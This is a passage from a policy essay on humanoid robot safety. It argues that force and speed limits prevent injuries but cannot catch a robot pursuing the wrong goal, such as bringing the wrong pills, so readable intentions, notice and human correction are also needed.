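One could argue that people don't need to read a humanoid's intentions if a verified layer prevents it from hurting them. Lift passengers rely on the door sensor and brakes, and few know which floor the lift will go to next. Fixed limits on speed and force are also easier to inspect than a neural network's goals, and they protect people who couldn't use even a perfect signal, such as a toddler or someone looking the other way. The best classifier for reading goals inside π0.5 was right only about three times in four, and people who hear a robot's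 explanations may trust it without predicting its behaviour any better.

To prevent collisions, regulators should require a working safety layer before elaborate displays, because signals can't protect people who miss them. The incidents in Cupertino and Xinjiang also suggest that limiting where and how fast a robot moves near people matters more than explaining its dance movements better.

But a humanoid can do a lot of harm without hitting anyone. It could bring an old man the wrong pills at a safe speed and put them down gently. It could throw away a contract, let a stranger into the house or leave a gas ring on. A layer that checks only distance and force would allow all of these. In the cup example, taking a full cup and taking an empty one involve almost the same movement. Whether it is wrong depends on what the owner wants, which a force sensor can't measure.

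Designers could add rules about objects, such as never handling medicine. Such rules are worth having for the worst cases, but the robot must recognize the objects reliably, and the rules soon prevent useful work. Many people would want a humanoid so that it could bring them their pills. A rule that allowed the right pills and barred the wrong ones would have to specify the robot's goal, which the safety layer was supposed to make irrelevant.

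A safety layer also works better if people can read the robot. Someone who knows the robot is about to turn left can step right, so it doesn't have to stop. Staff are less likely to switch the layer off if there are fewer needless stops. Readable behaviour can also help people notice that the layer has failed. If a robot normally slows down when somebody comes near and one day it doesn't, a person who is used to it slowing down will move away.

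Protection against injury should therefore depend first on the safety layer, with the robot's intentions serving only as a backup. Preventing mistakes about what somebody wants has to depend mainly on notice of what the robot intends and on correction. The EU's definition of high-risk reflects concern about injuries much more than concern about these mistakes. A humanoid that uses a conventional laser scanner for safety could fall outside the high-risk duties on transparency and oversight, even if a vision-language-action (VLA) model decides which pills it carries.
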